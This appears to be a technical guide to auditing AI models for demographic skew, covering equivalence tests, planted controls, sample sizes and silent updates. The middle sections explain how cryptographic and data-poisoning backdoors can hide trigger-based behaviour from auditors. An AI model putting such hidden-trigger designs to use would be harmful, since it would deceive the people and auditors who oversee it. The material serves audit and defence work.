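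A null result is informative if the auditor states the smallest effect the audit could detect, shows that the audit can find a skew of known size, and calculates the largest effect consistent with the data. Vohra and Ravikiran did all three in their audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, where no demographic difference was significant after correction.

### How small an effect the audit could detect

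The minimum detectable effect in a finished audit is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. Vohra and Ravikiran's figures for the gap between Black and White applicants varied widely.

| Outcome | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Hiring, ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.064 points |
| Hiring, yes-or-no decisions | 0.47 percentage points |
| Hiring, rankings, first 150 lists | 0.251 places |
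| Hiring, rankings, all 750 lists | 0.074 places |
| Lending, rankings | 0.132 places |
| Triage, rankings | 0.232 places |

The audit tested whether rankings contained a penalty as large as the 0.067 places Lukk had reported for Asian claimants. With the first 150 hiring lists, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was almost four times that size, so finding nothing was very weak evidence that no such penalty existed.

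An audit misses a true effect exactly the size of its minimum detectable effect one time in five, and it sometimes detects a smaller one. The calculation of that minimum also assumes that the prompts, labels and analysis all work as intended.

### Planted controls

A faulty labeller can produce a convincing null result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three language models score research proposals. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals. If an auditor used a judge like that, almost any two groups would get nearly equal scores, with a small margin of error.

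A planted control is a skew of known size that the auditor inserts to check whether the audit can find it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings, apparently measured in standard deviations.

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

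The estimates followed the planted sizes, but the audit could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. The penalty in dispute, 0.067 places, is about 0.06 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the controls therefore show that the audit would find a large disparity, but do not show that it would find one of the size Lukk reported.

A planted control tests only the steps of the audit that come after the point where the auditor inserts it. Changing the recorded results tests only the statistics. Replacing some pictures of men with pictures of women before labelling also tests the labeller. To test the whole audit, including the prompts, the auditor has to change the behaviour of a copy of the model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their secretly biased versions.

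The planted skew should be about the size of the smallest one that matters, because an audit that finds a 50-point shift could still miss a 3-point one. The auditor should also plant it many times, since a single success could be luck. An audit with an 80% chance of detecting the skew should find it about 16 times out of 20. The people who label and analyse the outputs shouldn't know which batches contain it.

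### The equivalence test, step by step

An equivalence test reverses the usual question. Instead of asking whether the data rule out zero, it asks whether they rule out every effect large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard version, called two one-sided tests, which researchers first used to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It has four steps:

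1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Assume that the true effect equals the margin in the positive direction, and test whether the estimate is surprisingly far below it.
3. Assume that the true effect equals the margin in the negative direction, and test whether the estimate is surprisingly far above it.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin.

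Using all 750 hiring lists, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that Black applicants ranked 0.008 places higher than White applicants, with a standard error of 0.027. They used Lukk's margin of 0.067. The estimate is 0.059 below the positive margin, or about 2.2 standard errors, and 0.075 above the negative one, or about 2.8. Both tests are significant, and the p-value to report is the larger one, 0.013.

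Equivalently, the effect passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. Here the interval runs from about −0.036 to 0.052.

The equivalence bound is the end of the interval farther from zero, the largest effect that the data still allow. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that any hiring penalty in the rankings is at most 0.052 places. That figure is cautious, because the interval extends 0.052 places toward an advantage for Black applicants but only about 0.036 toward a penalty.

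They reported no equivalence test for rankings in lending or triage, and neither set of rankings could have passed one. Even if the estimates had been zero, the 90% intervals would have reached 0.077 places in lending and 0.137 in triage, both beyond the equivalence margin.

The hiring result also has a weakness. The test failed on the first 150 lists, with a bound of 0.174 places, and Vohra and Ravikiran added the other 600 after seeing that estimate. They disclosed this, but an auditor who keeps adding data until the test passes will sometimes pass a model that should fail.

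### Four possible results

Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test gives four possible results, and published audits of hiring provide an example of each.

| | 95% interval includes zero | 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| **90% interval inside the margins** | Any effect is too small to matter: Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring rankings, 750 lists | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter: their hiring ratings, before correction for multiple tests |
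| **90% interval crosses or lies beyond a margin** | Undetermined: their hiring rankings, 150 lists | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter: GPT-3.5-turbo in the audit by Gao and colleagues, if the margin is 1 percentage point |

Black applicants had a 0.047-point advantage in the hiring ratings, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The interval excludes zero, but the equivalence bound of 0.084 points is just inside the margin of 0.090. It would therefore be misleading to summarize the result as either "no effect" or "a significant effect".

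*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends that regulators use three verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval is inside the margins, fails if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise gets "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. To pass an equivalence test like this, a company has to provide enough data to show that any gap is small, whereas under an ordinary significance test it has a better chance of a clean result if the sample is small.

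### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, which statistics can't supply. Regulators sometimes set it, as in Colorado's draft insurance rules, which use a 5% price gap. Vohra and Ravikiran used the effects reported by an earlier study. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This is a poor fallback for an audit, because the auditor with the smallest budget would apply the most lenient standard.

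An auditor who hasn't set a margin in advance can still report the bound, as Zhang and Yang do by giving the size of effect that their data exclude. Readers can then compare the bound with whatever they consider harmful, but the auditor shouldn't then choose a margin just outside it and say the model passed.

Published claims of equal performance rarely set a numerical margin in advance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had done so. Equal averages can also hide many changes in individual answers. In 128 of Singh's 145 comparisons where two models had identical accuracy, the models got different questions right. An audit should therefore report the number of discordant pairs in each direction as well as the net shift.

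### Each halving quadruples the sample

Lakens's sample-size formula, adapted to matched yes-or-no outcomes, gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero:

*pairs = 8.56 × discordant share ÷ margin²*

If 20% of pairs are discordant, the requirement grows as follows.

| Margin | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 6 points | about 480 |
| 3 points | about 1,900 |
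| 1.5 points | about 7,600 |
| 0.75 points | about 30,500 |

These figures are only about 9% higher than those for detecting an effect of the same size, but they rise quickly if the model has a small, harmless skew. With a true shift of 1 point and a margin of 3, the auditor needs about 3,100 pairs instead of 1,900. Singh's tables use 6.18 in place of 8.56, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing.

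No audit can reach a margin of zero, so "the model has no skew" is never a justified conclusion.

### Triggers that nobody tested

An equivalence bound applies only to the prompts that the auditor sampled. If 500 words pass, the 501st could still have a 50-point effect.

Choosing words at random lets an auditor put an upper limit on how many have a skew. If 300 random words from a list of 20,000 show no skew, and the test would have caught any skew that mattered, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the list, or 200 words, has one. The result gives no limit for composite triggers, and the same list contains about 200 million pairs.

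### Backdoors that no set of queries can find

A larger search would not find some hidden behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. To sell approvals secretly, the company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the decision when an application contains a secret signal.

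The signal is a digital signature. Whoever holds the secret key can compute a valid signature for any application and hide it in small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The model contains a check that overrides the normal decision when a valid signature is present. This check doesn't use the secret key, which is needed only to produce signatures.

The theorem covers any procedure for training a classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. If they do exist, no auditor with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, however cleverly they choose their queries. Seeing examples of signed applications doesn't help the auditor sign a new one.

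This result limits auditors who can only send queries. Someone who reads the model's code or weights might notice the signature check, even if they couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain simple networks, even full access does not reveal the backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that those networks have a single layer with random weights, and that later extensions to language models rely on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

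The theorem is about classifiers, but the basic method should also work on a generator, which could check a prompt for a signature before producing an image. The attacker would need to hide the signature in the prompt, for example in a string of odd characters or a pattern of spacing. An ordinary user would almost never type a valid signature by accident.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors introduced through poisoned training data can't have this kind of protection if the model learns the trigger rule only from the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

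Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. In one experiment, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. The altered models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the altered models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

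The proof is of limited use to an auditor because it gives the defender labelled examples of the trigger, which someone searching for an unknown trigger lacks. In another experiment, the defender used a search tool to find examples of triggers that required several strings at once. This worked for up to eight strings but mostly failed for ten, and the tool had to be given the trigger's output, which was one fixed phrase. A demographic skew only changes percentages, so each example would carry much less information.

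### What ordinary usage can reveal

A skew meant to affect many ordinary users has to respond to prompts they actually write, so it is much easier to find than one triggered by a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires the inputs that set off an undetectable backdoor to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. An auditor who samples real usage can therefore put an upper limit on a skew's total effect without knowing the trigger. The total effect is the share of prompts that contain the trigger times the shift in output for those prompts.

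Suppose the auditor runs the same real prompts through the audited model and a reference model, and 20% of the pairs are discordant. About 68,500 prompts are enough to test for an overall difference of 0.5 percentage points. If the model passes, no trigger can be both common and strong unless another skew cancels it out. For example, a trigger that causes a 50-point shift could affect at most about 1% of prompts.

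A passing result doesn't rule out considerable harm. If a service generates 10 million pictures of people a day, an overall shift of 0.5 percentage points changes 50,000 of them. An audit can also miss a skew if software adds the trigger. An app could insert a signature into selected users' prompts without their seeing it, so the sample has to contain the prompts that reach the model, not just the words users typed.

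Developers can do this kind of sampling before a release. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a new model answers real requests that users sent to an older one, and the company measures how often the new model misbehaves. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, coverage then depends only on generating enough data and checking it with a sensitive enough method. AlgeriaTech reports that the method can't reliably find behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

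A demographic skew would be harder to find this way than most misbehaviour. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous answer on its own, but there is nothing wrong with a single picture of a female professor. The skew appears only when the auditor compares many outputs with a reference.

The main weakness of the usage argument is that a low overall rate can hide severe harm to a few people. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions a particular minority, a trigger that changed the output for every such prompt would move the overall rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Yet members of that minority could encounter the skew every time they used the model. For example, a random sample of programming requests would probably have contained almost none of the group names that CrowdStrike used to find DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

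The auditor can fix this by sampling more prompts from small groups than their share of usage would give. With 1,900 pairs per group, the auditor can test a 3-point margin in each, though someone still has to decide which groups to include.

### Changes after the audit

Even a sound result describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. Developers can later change the weights, the hidden system prompt, the filters or the rules that determine which model answers a request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model now in service was the one described in its safety evaluation.

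The same model name can refer to different versions over time. All nine companies offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that stays tied to a single version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the model. Six of the nine had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing.

Such changes seem to be common. In just over four months, Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes in about 15% of the endpoints they monitored. One provider told them it makes changes regularly.

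Huang and Hooker advise sending all requests within a short period and recording the time and model version for each one. An auditor can then rerun a small part of the audit at intervals, with the planted controls, and repeat the whole audit if any result has changed. The auditor also has to use the same labeller each time.

### Wording the conclusion

An audit's conclusion should state the effect, its uncertainty and the test conditions, so that readers don't mistake a null result for proof of fairness. Singh's reporting standard for compressed models is easy to adapt to audits. It includes a margin, a paired test, the discordant pairs, the required sample size and the individual outputs.

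Here are two possible conclusions to the same imaginary audit, one for a positive finding and one for a null result. All names, dates and figures are invented.

> This example of a positive finding uses invented figures. Adding "cinematic" to a prompt raises the share of images showing a woman by 8.0 percentage points more in Model X than in its base model (95% interval 6.1 to 9.9). The auditors chose this test and a margin of 3 points in advance. On 3 and 4 March they ran 4,000 base prompts about people at work, with and without the word, through version 2.1 of Model X and through the base model. In Model X, 620 pairs showed a woman only with the word and 180 only without it. In the base model, the counts were 460 and 340. None of 20 arbitrary words raised the share by over 2.4 points more in Model X than in the base model. People who labelled 300 images from each condition, without seeing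 the prompts, found no change in labelling errors large enough to explain the result. The audit does not establish what caused the skew or whether anyone intended it, and it did not cover the developer's app.

> This sample null finding uses invented figures. The auditors did not detect a larger effect of "cinematic" on the share of images showing a woman in Model X than in the base model. They estimated the difference at 0.4 percentage points (90% interval −1.2 to 2.0), within the 3-point margin they had fixed in advance. In Model X, 470 of 4,000 pairs gained a woman when the prompt included the word and 330 lost one. In the base model, 462 gained one and 338 lost one. The audit had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 points, and the auditors found 17 of 20 planted shifts of 3 points. The result is an average over prompts about people at work, so the difference could be larger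 for some kinds of prompt. It applies to version 2.1 as tested on 3 and 4 March, and a change to the model or its system prompt would require a new test. The auditors did not test other words or combinations.
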